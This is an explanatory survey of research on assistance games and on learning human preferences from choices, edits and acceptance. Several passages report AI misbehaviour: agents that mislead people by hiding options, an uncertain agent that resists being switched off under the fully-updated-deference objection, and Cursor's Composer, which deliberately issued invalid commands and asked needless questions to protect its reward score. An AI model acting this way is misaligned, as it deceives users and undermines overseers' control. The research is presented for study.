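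Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can't solve this problem just by treating the score as evidence about the true reward instead of maximising it. Suppose a household robot gets the maximum score whenever it stands in the shower. The water may have short-circuited its sensor, or the shower may really be where it should be and the low scores elsewhere may be wrong. If any pattern of errors is possible, then for every world there is another with the same observed scores in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r. The robot can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. As a result, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

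An agent can still do badly when the errors are restricted. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds in which only two situations have false scores, good situations are plentiful, and the agent can reach any situation and stay there. If 100 situations might have false scores, an agent that tries to correct for them can still lose up to 99% of the reward it could have had.

The agent learns how good a situation is only by being in it, so if the shower distorts the sensor, every reading the robot gets about the shower is distorted. The remedy is to let the agent learn about a situation from somewhere else. Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of which distorts the agent's readings, and in each room the agent reads that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both rooms would be giving false readings, so the agent can be sure that both values are correct.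 But if each room gives a reading only about itself, the agent can't rule out that both rooms are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

Everitt and colleagues turn this into a general condition. If at most q situations give false readings, the agent can learn the true reward of any situation that it can assess either from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2q different situations. More than 2q readings are enough because most of them must be true.

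Watching a human choose meets this condition only in part. When the human walks towards the kitchen and away from the shower, the agent learns something about both rooms without entering either. But a choice mainly gives information about places the human can reach from where they are, so the agent may be able to learn about a given room from only a few places. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with two rooms, in which the human wants to be in the first. In the second, the agent's sensors show the human trying to stay, whatever the human does. The human's actions in the first room don't affect where the pair go next, so they reveal nothing about which room the human prefers. The agent concludes that the human prefers the second room and keeps them both there, which is the worst possible result.

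That paper reports a disagreement among researchers about whether an agent in an assistance game can be corrupted in this way. Some argued that such an agent has no incentive to tamper with its evidence, because its goal is the true reward. Others argued that it depends on its observations as much as a scored agent does. The example partly supports both sides, since the agent does not try to deceive itself but still ends up with a false belief that it cannot discover is wrong. Everitt and colleagues add that the example had to be much more elaborate than the shower one, so agents that learn from choices may be less vulnerable.

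They consider two other sources safer than watching, because the agent can learn about distant situations from both. One is stories, which describe what people value in almost any setting. The other is careful evaluation by a human where the sensors are reliable, such as in a laboratory. They expect an agent that uses several sources to be the safest.

For an agent that has only a reward signal, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among many situations with high scores instead of seeking the highest score. Under the same favourable assumptions, if at most one situation in a thousand has a false score, the average regret is at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee weakens when the agent has to keep moving between situations to collect reward, and they describe their version for that case as unsuitable for practical use.

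### What the agent lets the human see

An agent that learns from choices has no score to tamper with, but it can affect what the human sees before choosing. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as a way to remove the incentive to deceive that reinforcement learning from human feedback creates. Emmons and colleagues support part of this claim and qualify the rest.

The supporting example has an agent install CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips, on a remote machine. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 points if it failed. The machine keeps no log unless the agent switches logging on. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the human should skip it and the pair score 0. With a log, the human runs the experiment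 only when the installation worked, and the pair average half a point. The best policy is therefore to switch logging on, even though this exposes the agent's failures. Earlier research had shown that training on human approval can reward an agent for hiding error messages.

The same holds whenever the human knows everything the agent knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that the pair can then always reach the best result without the agent withholding anything. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world but leave the human better informed. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can allow for what it hides, and so is less certain about the world but not systematically mistaken. In practice, though, few people know the policy of the machine they are using.

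An agent can have a reason to interfere when it knows something the human doesn't. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and some of them won't work with the other software on the machine. The agent knows which ones, but can communicate this only by removing versions from the list. Its best action is to remove those. The human can then take the list at face value and pick any version on it.

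Whether this counts as hiding information depends on what the human knows. The shorter list is less informative than the full one if the human has no idea why versions are missing, but more informative if they know that the agent removes exactly the incompatible ones. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the agent's policy as a whole leaves the human no worse informed than it could, even if some of its individual actions do. The incentive to remove items disappears if the agent can simply tell the human which versions work, but the researchers expect it to persist in practice because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

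The agent may also interfere to find out what the human wants. For example, suppose a human has to choose between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. They care a little about the brand of processor and a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips. The agent will later have to choose between a graphics machine and an ordinary one on their behalf, but the human's choice now would reveal only which brand they prefer. So the agent makes one of the computers look like a graphics machine and watches what the human does. It misleads the human about their options so that it can make better decisions later.

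A human willing to teach could solve this without deception by using the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary". Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible, because the two sides would have to agree on it and the human would have to ignore what they want at that moment. Letting the human state the preference is simpler and removes this incentive. If the two can send each other messages, they don't need interference for either purpose.

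Human error is another reason for the agent to show a summary instead of the full manual. For example, a human might have to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual gives the exact values, while the summary identifies only the better setting. With the summary, the human compares an average value of 4 with 0. At β = 1, the exponential choice model predicts the right choice 98% of the time and an average result of 3.93. With the manual, the human compares 1 with 0 half the time and chooses wrongly in 27% of those cases, which lowers the average result to 3.86.

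This conclusion depends on the choice model. The formula makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in value, so an agent that assumes it will prefer to make them look further apart. But a person who had read in the manual which setting was better might well choose it every time. An agent with a poor model of human error could therefore withhold useful information from someone who would have had no trouble using it.

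Hiding options also has a drawback when the human knows something the agent doesn't. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among products, each with one quality that only the human could see and another that the agent might see. When the agent hid a product, it conveyed what it knew about that product but kept the human from using what they knew about it. The agent had a stronger incentive to hide products when it knew more that the human did not.

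In all these examples the agent interferes because doing so serves the human's preference, which is an important difference from the agent that jams the counter. This difference is less reassuring if the agent is wrong about the preference, because the human might have noticed the mistake from the options the agent removed.

### Uncertainty and the off switch

A human who notices a mistake needs to be able to stop the agent. A supporter of assistance games would argue that an agent uncertain about the human's preference has a reason to allow this. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and the main objection to it. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, founded CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

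The office-supplies game illustrates the argument. Suppose θ is 0.8 or 0.2 and the materials for any batch are worth 50 points. Making 90 paperclips then gains 22 points if θ is 0.8 and loses 32 if it is 0.2. If the human stops the agent, it makes nothing and the result is 0. The figures below are the author's arithmetic and compare an agent that goes ahead regardless with one that lets the human stop it.

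| Agent's belief in θ = 0.8 | Goes ahead regardless | Human can stop it and makes no mistakes | Human can stop it and is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 15.3 |
| 0.95 | 19.3 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| 0.99 | 21.5 | 21.8 | 20.7 |

When the agent is 75% sure, letting a reliable human intervene nearly doubles the expected result. The agent accepts the correction because the human knows something it does not, so it needs no separate rule requiring it to obey. The benefit shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the human is wrong 5% of the time, the benefit disappears once the agent is about 96.5% sure. Above that level, the agent expects to lose more from mistaken interventions than it gains from correct ones.

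The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised this objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. The table gives the agent only two options, going ahead or submitting, but a capable agent can also refuse to stop, find out what it still needs to know, and then act. In the example, being stopped is worth 0, while asking whether the human wants paperclips or staples and then making the right one is worth 22. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to consult the human, but not to let the human switch it off.

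The agent should serve the human fairly well if one of its two values of θ is correct, but it can misinterpret their choices if neither is. For example, the human might reach for the switch because they want no office supplies at all. An agent that considers only a preference for paperclips and a preference for staples will take this as evidence for staples. Astral Codex Ten gives a more extreme example, in which a machine has learned to care about people's favourite colour but nothing else they value. Once it finds out what the colour is, it has nothing left to learn from them, so their protests don't change its plans. The post argues that the same reasoning applies if the learned preference is only slightly different from the real one.

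The post also reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, partly about whether anyone knows how to build such an agent. The post had relayed MIRI's view that modern training methods offer no obvious way to build in uncertainty about a human's preference. Russell answered that this is at most a limitation of deep learning, and that future systems may combine it with more programmable methods. Yudkowsky conceded that people can train systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments that the programmers fully understand. But he thought nobody can direct a system at things in the outside world, as opposed to patterns in its sensor data. Woodward and colleagues' work fits his description, since they trained deep networks to infer a partner's goal, but on a grid where the program had access to the position of every lemon.

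They also disagreed about how much designers gain by having an agent learn preferences instead of programming them in. The post had suggested that designers would still have to get the rule for inferring preferences from behaviour right at the first attempt. Russell compared this to writing down a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of an enormous number, because the method is far easier to get right and one can prove that it works. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that if the rule is wrong, the agent will pursue whatever it has learned, and having learned it from people will not make the agent any more willing to stop.

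Russell also maintained that the agent would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original argument. He described an agent that starts with a weak prior over many possible preferences and gradually narrows them down. It would remain uncertain while it is most likely to be wrong, which is when the human most needs the switch.

This answers the objection for an agent that only lacks evidence. The human who wants no office supplies would be safe if the agent had considered "neither" a possibility from the start, because reaching for the switch would then have made it more likely. It doesn't help when the agent misinterprets the evidence. In Everitt and colleagues' example with the two rooms, the agent considers the true preference possible but never learns it, however long it watches, because it misperceives what the human does in the only room where the human's choices are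 informative.

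## Training an agent to help with a goal it cannot see

Woodward and colleagues' agents had to work out which of two kinds of object their partner wanted. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an agent with rewards and then had it help without receiving any, but their task has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

### A house that only the human can see

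The task is a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A human and an agent build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human sees the finished house, as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every combination of cell and block type separately gives over 20,000 actions, although a player can reach only nearby cells.

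The goals are houses that people built in an earlier study, shrunk where necessary to fit the grid. Because real houses have a regular structure, a few of the human's actions can reveal a lot about the rest of the house. The agent needs very little information for some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, but to add the final decorations it must know exactly what the human wants.

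The pair earns one point each time either of them correctly places or breaks a block, and loses one point for each incorrect action. The total measures how much closer the house is to completion. If the house starts 300 actions from completion and ends 60 away, the pair has earned 240 points, whoever did the work. The agent still has a reason to help, because training discounts later rewards by 5% per step. A correct block counts for only about half as much 14 steps later, so the pair does better when the agent builds parts the human has not reached yet.

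### Training with the answer, working without it

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed the policy of a simulated human who knows the goal, which turns the agent's problem into a POMDP. They then trained a neural network to find a best response. The network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

- the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house
- the probability of each action the human might take next
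- a probability for each of the agent's own actions
- an estimate of the reward still to come.

The agent uses these outputs in a tree search, the method that the program AlphaZero used to play chess and Go. AlphaZero could look ahead because it knew the rules and could tell who had won. In an assistance game, the human's next action and the reward both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero has to predict them. In each simulation, it tries an action, samples a likely human response, works out the resulting grid, and averages the reward over the houses it considers possible. If it gives an 80% chance that a cell should hold stone, placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. During training, it runs 100 simulations per move and tries the promising actions more often.

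The search adds each imagined human response to the history that the network reads, so the network's prediction of the house changes during the search. The search can therefore value an action for what the human's response would reveal, which hindsight optimization cannot do. Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure how much this helps the agent.

After each batch of games, the training program compares the network's four outputs with the true house, the human's actions, the moves the search favoured and the rewards that followed. It then adjusts the network and starts the next batch. The full run had 500 rounds of 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million steps in total.

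Training therefore depends on known goals. The program stores every training house and uses it to calculate rewards and correct the network's predictions. After training, the agent receives no rewards and isn't told the goal, so it has to infer each new house from what happens in that game. It needs memory to do this. In a smaller test, the full agent built 25% of the house, while a version without memory built nothing useful.

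The test houses were new to the agent, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. The agent's prior is, in effect, whatever those houses have in common. The results do not show how well it would help someone build something other than a house, such as a bridge.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO tries actions, adds up the rewards that follow, and makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. An agent trained with PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the goal, but it hardly helped when it could not. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with a simulated human, and the human's actions include only placing and breaking blocks.

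| Agent | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Placing a block raises the reward on average only if the placement is more likely to be right than wrong. An untrained agent usually guesses wrong, so it first learns to leave the blocks alone. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which the agent controls only indirectly, so the effect of the agent's own actions is hard to detect. PPO has to use this noisy reward to learn both what the goal is and how to act on it.

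AssistanceZero seems to differ from the PPO agents mainly because it plans, by searching with its predictions about the house. The program also showed its network the true house after each training game, but that extra information probably doesn't fully explain its results. Laidlaw and colleagues gave some PPO agents the same prediction exercise, and the best of those built only 2.8% of the house. AssistanceZero needs the search only while it is learning, since the finished agent built just as much when it chose its actions directly from the network.

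The PPO agent that built 7.2% of the house earned points only for its own blocks. None of the PPO agents trained on the shared reward built more than 2.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues changed the reward to reduce the noise, but they warn that doing so "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous". If the human is about to place the last ten blocks of a wall, the shared reward gives the pair ten points whoever places them. An agent that earns points only for its own blocks gets nothing if the human finishes the wall, and up to ten if it stands in the human's way and finishes the wall itself.

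### Choosing a simulated human

An agent trained with a simulated human will help real people only if the two behave alike. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 games. In half of these games the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then compared three ways of simulating a human:

- Reward-maximising models learn to build the house as efficiently as they can. One of them, trained with PPO, approximates the exponential choice model.
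- Imitative models learn to predict what the recorded people did next.
- Combined models use a tree search to look for rewarding actions, but start from the imitative model's predictions and stay close to them.

The table gives the results for the best imitative and combined models. Cross-entropy is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to what people did. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000.

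| Simulated human | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitative | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Combined | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
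| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models predicted people badly and built far too fast. This is some evidence against the exponential choice model in a large task, although the PPO model had only one noise setting, and a noisier version might have built at a more human pace. The imitative model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated over a long game. The combined model predicted almost as well and built at close to human speed, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned how closely the search had to follow the imitative model.

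They also trained an agent with each simulated human and tested it with all the others. Agents trained with the combined models generally did best, and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst.

The search in the combined model assumes that the agent will do nothing. The simulated human therefore plans as if alone, even though some of the games its imitative part learned from included a helper. An agent trained this way has little reason to expect deliberate teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* proved that, when a designer doesn't know whether people will teach, wrongly assuming they won't is safer than wrongly assuming they will.

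### Comparison with other assistants

Most AI assistants learn differently, so Laidlaw and colleagues built Minecraft versions of two common methods. The first resembles an autocomplete tool such as GitHub Copilot. It learned from 10,000 simulated games, with the blueprint removed, to predict the human's next action, and it acts when it is confident in the prediction. The second is the same agent, fine-tuned to imitate the experienced player who helped in the recorded games.

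| Agent | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete-style | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert's help | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison favours AssistanceZero, which was trained with the same simulated human used in the test. The fine-tuned agent was trained on only nine games of expert help, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings to improve its performance.

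A study with 16 people removed the first of these advantages. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round alone, they built it without help, with the fine-tuned agent, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied between participants, and nobody told them which helper they had. Their average helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the fine-tuned agent and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test).

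Participants were impressed by how the agent learned from corrections. In one case, the agent had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Nobody had programmed it to do this. If most houses in training had level walls, one broken block is evidence that the human doesn't want the rest of the row either.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that the usual method of asking people to compare single responses would not work well in Minecraft, because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They add that fine-tuning alone often comes close to the full method in language models. Even so, the study can't show that assistance games produce better assistants than the method they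 are meant to replace. It also didn't test their claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the human could always see what the agent had built, so the agent had little to hide.

### The same method for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing to train chat assistants in the same way. A language model would play the human, after reading a written description of a task that serves as the hidden goal. The human and the agent would take turns sending messages until the human ended the conversation. A second language model, which would also know the task, would then judge whether the agent had completed it.

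The agent would then have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation and it would not be told the task at the start. It would also gain less from deception, since convincing the human that the work was finished would not convince a judge that had been given the task. This second benefit depends on the judge, which is also a language model and can make mistakes.

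Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) built something close to this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, although their purpose was to compare simulated humans. They had a language model summarise what each person wanted in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used these summaries as goals. The simulated human and two judges saw the goal, but the agent saw only the messages. The judges scored the agent's work after a conversation of up to five exchanges.

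Four copies of the same small language model each trained with a different simulated human. Three of the simulated humans were language models instructed to play a user, and the fourth was a language model fine-tuned on what real people had written in WildChat. The table shows how often each trained agent beat the original model, first on real requests with a panel of language models as judges, and then in a study where people chose between two agents' replies.

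| Simulated human in training | Wins on real requests | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing model, real opening message and a personality | 61.3% | – |
| Model fine-tuned on real people's messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The study had 283 participants, who worked on blog posts, creative writing or personal statements. Training the agent with the basic role-playing model made no detectable difference to them, although it raised the agent's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in simulations with that same model. When its partner was the fine-tuned simulated human, this agent scored only 72.9, while the agent trained with that partner scored 82.5.

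Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and predictable and to write well-organised messages, while real people leave things out and phrase their requests confusingly. Using a larger language model for the role-playing did not significantly improve the agent, but fine-tuning a larger model to imitate people raised the agent's win rate on real requests to 75%. In the Minecraft experiments, the agent also benefited from a partner that had learned from recordings of people.

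The fine-tuned partner gave the largest advantage over the basic role-playing one in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and no significant advantage in mathematics or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on problems with a correct answer depends mainly on the agent's ability to solve them. But the judges checked only one reply in each conversation against a list of requirements, so higher scores could come from inferring the goal better or from writing better. The agents were also very small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may gain less.

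### Inferring a preference from edits

In shared writing, the agent produces a draft and the human changes what they do not like. Asking people about their preferences in advance may not be a good substitute for learning from those changes. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to make 750 choices between imagined situations where they might want help with a draft. The effort of writing influenced their choices most and urgency did not influence them, yet participants ranked urgency as the most important factor. A system built on their stated preferences predicted their choices 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for one built on their earlier choices. Neither is far above the 50% expected from guessing.

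In CIPHER, a method from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), a language model compares the agent's draft with the human's edited version and writes a description of the preference that best explains the changes. The agent stores this description with the draft's context and uses such descriptions to guide later drafts. If the human changes little or nothing, the agent keeps the preference it used for that draft.

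*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) includes a similar method for summaries. After each edit, a language model lists the person's preferences about sentence length, tone, punctuation and so on, and the agent follows the list in its next summary. The model must also consider the changes that the person did not make. A simpler method in the paper shows the agent earlier drafts with their edits, without stating the preferences.

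An unchanged draft is weaker evidence of approval than it looks. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers who were asked to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion made far fewer and smaller edits than the researchers had expected. Suppose people leave a draft unchanged 95% of the time if its style suits them and 70% of the time if it does not. If an agent starts out undecided and the person leaves the draft unchanged, it should be only 58% sure that the style suits them (0.95 ÷ 1.65). If the person edits the draft, the agent should be 86% sure that the style was wrong (0.30 ÷ 0.35). An agent that treats every unchanged draft as approval could stay wrong about the person's preference for a long time.

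The draft also affects what the human writes. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives an example in which a simulated user wants an explanation of hot dogs for young children. The agent's draft uses a question-and-answer format, and the user simplifies the language but keeps the format. An agent that learned from the edited text would conclude that the user likes questions and answers. The user was mostly choosing among texts close to the draft, so the option set in the choice model has to consist mostly of those texts.

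An edit can also concern only the facts of one case, with no bearing on later ones. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that plans outreach and writes the emails, ignores email edits that do not involve format or style, such as a corrected date. If someone replaces "Best regards" with "Thanks", the system records the change together with the purpose of the email. It records edits to plans in the same way. For example, it might record that the user removed two people from a list but kept two others who were both faculty members.

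### Training directly on edits

An agent can also learn from edits without describing the preference in words. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a developer can use the same edit in three ways: use the edited text as a demonstration to imitate, treat the edited text as preferred to the draft in a comparison, or use the amount of editing as a negative reward.

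Their analysis relies on a choice model for edits. Under this model, if an ideal agent would write "Thanks" four times as often as "Best regards", people are four times as likely to change "Best regards" into "Thanks" as to do the reverse. People also sometimes turn a draft straight into the ideal text. Under these assumptions, imitation works well when people fix everything at once. If they fix only part of the draft, the edited text is still a poor example to imitate, but it is probably better than the draft, so comparing the two is useful.

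Misra and colleagues tested this with simulated users who had several hidden preferences, such as wanting a brief text with bullet points. Thorough users edited drafts to fit all their preferences, while partial users edited for only some of them at a time. The table shows how much editing the trained agent's drafts needed in a final test, as a proportion of their length. All the users in that test were thorough.

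| How the agent learned | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and comparisons together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained agents | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

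As predicted, imitation barely helped with summaries when the training edits were partial. Comparisons were less consistent than the theory might suggest and made summaries worse with thorough users. The method in the last row starts with all three trained agents and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was never the best, but it had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method. Misra and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning version, which penalises the amount of editing, and no real people took part.

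### Acceptance as a reward score

Programming tools collect simpler feedback, because the human often just accepts or ignores a suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted and rejected suggestions differed according to the programmer's habits, the project's preferences and the code being edited. Its filter uses such features to predict whether a particular programmer will accept a suggestion, and holds back those likely to be rejected. The filter still infers something about a person, but it predicts whether they will accept one suggestion, not their goal for the whole task.

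Cursor, a code editor, uses acceptance as a reward score. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the score, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average:

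0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company sets this threshold by choosing the size of the rewards. In an assistance game, the threshold would depend on how much the particular human minds being interrupted, which the agent would have to infer.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

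A rejection does not show why the programmer turned down a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that records a rejection whenever the programmer does something else or fails to press the Tab key within ten seconds, even if they are still reading the suggestion. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 17,500 comments from CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, that developers had rejected. Only 18.3% of the rejections were due to personal preference. Another 23.7% reflected deliberate design trade-offs, and in other cases the comment was redundant or irrelevant to the change under review. Developers often explained their reasons in a reply, which an agent could use to infer a preference, but scoring the rejection as −0.25 discards this information.

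*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which carries out whole tasks. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated version every five hours. An updated version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and users sent it 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are Cursor's own figures, published without margins of error.

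The agent also found ways to raise its score without helping. The company had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. In an assistance game, a question is worth asking if the answer might change what the agent does, but Composer's questions protected its score even when the answer made no difference. The company changed the reward after noticing that the agent was making fewer edits.

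Jackson, Trapani and colleagues prefer real users to simulated ones because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The experiments with role-playing models support their concern. But Laidlaw and colleagues' training program had data on which house the simulated human wanted, so it could calculate the true reward for every block. Nobody has that information about a real programmer, so Cursor has to use substitutes such as whether an edit stays in the code.

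## When the human's choice is a poor guide

An agent learns something false if it mistakes slow reading for a rejection, but choices can also mislead it in more lasting ways. When the agent updates its belief about θ, it assumes that the choices come from one human who knows what they want and usually picks the better option. It also assumes that it has correctly listed the options the human is choosing from and that the true preference is among those it considers. If any of these assumptions is wrong, watching more choices may not correct the error and can make it worse.

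### The human is still finding out what they like

Suppose a human eats pasta every evening and knows from experience that red sauce makes a good dinner half the time. They have never tried white sauce, which would make a good dinner 80% of the time. If their first dinner with white sauce is bad, which has a 20% chance of happening, their average for white sauce is zero, so they ask for red from then on. An agent that assumes the human knows what they like will take these requests as a clear preference and keep serving red. The pair then has an average of 0.3 fewer good dinners per evening than they would with white sauce, and each request makes the agent surer that red is the right choice.

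*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation mathematically. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player repeatedly pulls one of several levers, or arms, each with its own unknown average payout. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, the agent decides which to pull, and the human sees the payout. The agent sees only the suggestions and its own pulls.

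If the human already knows which arm is best and suggests it more often than any other, the agent can pull whichever arm the human has suggested most often. Its expected total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. In an ordinary bandit problem, where the player has to learn from the payouts, the regret of any strategy grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

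The same rule can fail permanently when the human is still learning, as it does with the pasta. Chan and colleagues prove that in some games the average loss per round never falls to zero. They also prove that a different agent can avoid this, provided the human most often suggests the arm with the best average so far. This agent must keep trying every arm forever, but less and less often. For example, it could serve white sauce on evenings 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which is only nine of the first 1,000 evenings. As the human's average for white sauce approaches 80%, they start asking for it. On all other evenings, the agent serves what they ask for most.

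A human who chooses badly alone can be easy to help. Suppose the human asks for the same sauce after a good dinner and switches after a bad one. Alone, they eat well only 71% of the time, because they keep switching away from the white sauce. But the agent can tell from each request exactly how the last dinner went, so it can do as well as if it had tasted the dinners itself. More generally, the human's requests have to carry enough information about which option is best. With four options, identifying the best one for certain takes 2 bits, and being wrong at most 10% of the time takes at least 0.8 bits.

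Chan and colleagues tested this with four arms, 50 rounds and several simulated humans, and averaged the regret over 100,000 runs. They trained one agent for each kind of human, then paired every agent with every kind of human. The table shows how much three of the agents changed the average total payout, compared with no help.

| How the simulated human chooses | Agent has the right model | Agent assumes the human already knows the best arm | Agent assumes the human picks the best arm so far |
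|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with some random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |
| Already knows the best arm | +1.46 | +1.46 | +0.24 |

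An agent that assumed a settled preference was worse than no help for four of the five learners, partly because it drew the wrong conclusions from what it saw. For three of the learners, its estimate of the payouts was worse after five choices than before it had seen any.

The last column suggests that a rough model of learning can be good enough, since it helped all four of the learners who had room to improve. Other wrong models did harm. For example, an agent trained for the human who switches after a loss lowered the payout by 0.60 for the human who picks the arm that has done best so far.

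In another version of the game, the agent chose in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human pull one. The trained agent first tried all the arms so that the human could see their rewards, then let the human choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm the human seemed to like best. An agent that assumed the human's preference was already settled skipped the first stage.

All the humans in these tests were simple algorithms, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles a person trying out pasta sauces. Seven years later, Chan still thought it important that an agent can stop people from finding out what they like. But he worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and wrote that the paper would have been much stronger with data from real people. The paper also gave no practical way to model learning, because the agents' policies came from a general-purpose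 training method. He thought almost nobody in AI safety had built on the work, mainly because models of this kind were too hard to apply to large systems.

### The human has a bias

Suppose a human can eat a biscuit now or wait for a dinner worth 10 points, which the biscuit would spoil. Everyone values the biscuit at less than 10 points, but the exact value varies from person to person. Someone who plans ahead always waits, so their choice doesn't show how much they value the biscuit. A short-sighted person who counts later rewards at half their value takes the biscuit if it is worth more than 5 points to them. Their choice therefore shows whether they value the biscuit at more than 5, but only to an agent that knows about their bias. An agent that assumes they plan ahead would see them take the biscuit and wrongly conclude that they like it more than the dinner.

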